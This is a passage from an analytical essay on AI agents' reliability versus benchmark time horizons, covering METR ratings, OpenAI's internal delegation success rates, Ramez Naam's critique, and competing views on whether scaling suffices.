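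Models have also improved at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Two ratings are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR's reviews of individual models show a similar split. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. In September METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

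The research group Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index. Epoch AI's work is a narrow sample, but it shows that a model can lead a general index without being dependable enough for a particular employer.

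### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on ordinary work, because its researchers delegate real tasks to agents all day. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

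OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Both figures count only unaided successes. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

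The success rate doubled in about eight months, which is fast progress in capability but a small gain in reliability. The failure rate fell only from 77% to 54%, or 0.15 nines. Reaching a 90% success rate would require a further gain almost five times as large, measured in nines.

It's also unclear whether these results lag the benchmark trend, because the answer depends on the formula used. Under the half-life formula, going from 23% to 46% means that the half-life grew 1.9-fold, slightly less than one doubling, which would suggest that real work lags the trend. Under METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the same change means that the horizon grew nearly sixfold, a rate slightly faster than tenfold a year, which would suggest that real work keeps up.

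### Naam's critique

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI's performance on real work lags far behind its benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. He estimates benchmark horizons for recent models by converting their Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR's units. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for matching models.

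For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the gap was widening.

The conversion is one weakness. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Naam's 26.7 hours comes from a different index, at a stricter success rate. If the conversion is too generous to the models, the ratios are too large. Some of Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so Naam is right to call for more openness.

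The internal figures are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability. They may also keep the hardest jobs for themselves, which would make agents look better than they are. METR's suite avoids this problem because every model attempts the same tasks, but those tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, which much real work lacks.

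Impossible tasks could explain a large part of the gap at 80%. Some delegated tasks have no solution, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the task length at which an agent succeeds on 94% of tasks is about a tenth of the length at which it succeeds on 80%. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on all the rest to reach 80% overall, and this curve doesn't reach 100% at any positive length.

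This explanation works much less well for the other OpenAI result. With 15% of tasks impossible, a 46% success rate overall would mean 54% on the possible ones, which is still far from dependable. An employer might also reasonably expect an agent to recognise an impossible task and report it.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months and a 133-fold gap to about 25 months. The 50% results fit a delay of roughly this size, since OpenAI's agents now do about as well on real two-to-four-hour tasks as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks of similar length in August 2025. If real work follows the same trend one or two years behind, forecasts based on METR's chart are too early but not fundamentally wrong. The delay will keep growing if Naam is right that performance on real work improves more slowly. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell which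 is happening.

### Comparing agents with people

A fixed threshold such as 80% may also be unfair to agents, because people don't reach it on long tasks either. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, although METR estimated at the time that it succeeded on only half of tasks about 2.3 hours long.

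This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post projected that models would overtake METR's testers at every task length by September 2026. If the testers succeeded on 80% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by METR's data, the projected date would be April 2027.

The measure is useful for deciding whether to give a job to a person or a machine. But METR's testers are a weak standard, because they had little incentive to persist with long tasks and didn't know the projects. The fast doubling is also partly a geometric effect, because when two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in the slope of one moves their crossing point a long way.

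A model's human-relative horizon can be a misleading guide to reliability, because it can grow while the model gets worse at short tasks. In a worked example, people succeed on 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of 16-hour tasks, and a model has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. If the slope of the model's success curve is 0.88, it beats people on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. If the slope falls to 0.6 and nothing else changes, this human-relative horizon grows 17-fold, to about 76 hours, but the model's success rate on ten-minute tasks drops from 91% to 83%.

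Doing better than people also isn't enough when a use requires more reliability than people usually achieve. On 16-hour tasks, a model that failed 75% of the time would still do better than METR's testers.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts about time horizons were too bold. ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that at the start of 2025 there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress, such as a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. METR's measurement at the time put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projected an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025. Forum users pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only a little over an hour.

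Other forecasters were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours weeks later. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's old task suite can't confirm a figure that high, but by Naam's conversion the best model already had an *80%* horizon of 26.7 hours in September.

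*AI 2027* also predicted some progress too late. According to Mowshowitz, the doubling of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic put AI-assisted research several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. A forecast can therefore overestimate how dependably agents complete tasks while underestimating how much they speed up research. Researchers can benefit from agents that fail half the time if checking the results takes less time than doing the work.

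### Those who expect scaling to be nearly enough

Amodei is the most prominent defender of this position. He disputes that today's failures show the need for a new method. In his view, earlier models also lacked abilities that seemed to require one, and most of those abilities appeared with more compute, broader data and longer training. The record since he wrote his hypothesis in 2017 supports him on capability. GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes in 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours less than three years later.

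The record supports him less well on reliability. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the Princeton measurements found only small gains in consistency. Methods have also improved so much that his hypothesis hasn't been tested cleanly. Amodei told Patel that he was still uncertain mainly about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, and METR's November results were weakest on tasks of that kind.

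Another reason for optimism, according to Cotra, is that very long tasks can usually be split up. A year-long software project consists of many smaller jobs, so agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. But a 2,000-hour project contains 25 such tasks, and at 80% success on each, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.4%. The project would need much higher reliability or good checks between the parts. Cotra also doubts that splitting will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

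### Those who think new ideas are needed

Sutskever denies that good test results show a general ability to do the work. He argues that models generalise much worse than people. In his example to Patel, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first bug. He attributes this to developers designing reinforcement learning with the tests in mind, which makes models strong on the tests but unreliable on similar tasks. The results from inside OpenAI and Epoch AI fit this explanation well. He also expected pre-training to give way to something else, and that has held up, but reinforcement learning has improved models more than we would expect if scaling were simply exhausted.

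Marcus has the longest record of objecting to scaling. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and he disputes that a better predictor will eventually become a dependable reasoner. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published a year before GPT-4, was badly wrong as a forecast of capability. His complaint that the systems can't be trusted has held up much better. Models paired with proof checkers and test suites have succeeded, which also gives him some support because those tools work by explicit rules.

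LeCun thinks that predicting text is the wrong foundation, and favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His argument that errors multiply with every token depends on models being unable to correct their mistakes, but reasoning models sometimes do correct them. He has also underestimated how much models can learn from text. In January 2022 he told Fridman that even a vastly larger language model wouldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year, though answering them is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move a table.

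Coveney and Succi make the most mathematical case. They argue that even if language models keep improving, they can't reach the reliability that science demands with reasonable resources. One reason is the small scaling exponents. Another is that networks turn simple, bell-shaped inputs into outputs with much fatter tails, which lets them learn complicated patterns but may also make large errors more common. The third is that larger datasets contain more coincidental correlations.

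The link between fat tails and small exponents is a hypothesis that would need its own experiments. The argument about coincidences has a more obvious problem. A model that relied mainly on coincidences would do worse on held-out examples as the data grew, but in the measured ranges errors on those examples keep falling. Coveney and Succi recommend building more understanding of a problem's structure into the system. They don't give a date or name a particular product for the wall they predict, so their forecast is hard to score.

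The 2026 report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reaches a milder conclusion. Its panel of 12 experts credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that good new data are running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel looks to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning for further progress.

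Longer reasoning counts as scaling in the broad sense, so the panel mainly rejects the idea that larger training runs will be enough. Its point about data agrees with the earlier estimates of the text supply. Its point about compute is more debatable, because existing data centres could already support a training run many times larger than the largest listed in mid-2026. The panel also warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

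### Those who see an engineering and institutional problem

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

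This view fits the way people make other unreliable things safe. Air Canada's chatbot did harm because no employee checked its answer, and Waymo's service depends on maps, limited areas and remote staff as well as a good driving model. An organisation that adds a check, gives an agent fewer permissions or makes its actions reversible can use a less reliable model now, without waiting to find out whether scaling or a new idea will improve it enough.

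But human checking is harder to scale than agents are. If a company runs a thousand times as many tasks at the same error rate, people have to find a thousand times as many mistakes, so institutions still benefit greatly from a more reliable model. Better models could also do some of the checking, which would make human organisation less of a limit than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's economic effects would take decades to spread. That is harder to judge than a forecast of time horizons, because it is too early to tell whether they were right. Kapoor told reporters that the weak results METR found on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Those results fit his view, but an optimist could point out that the same tests showed models moving from clearly below the bar to just above it in a year.
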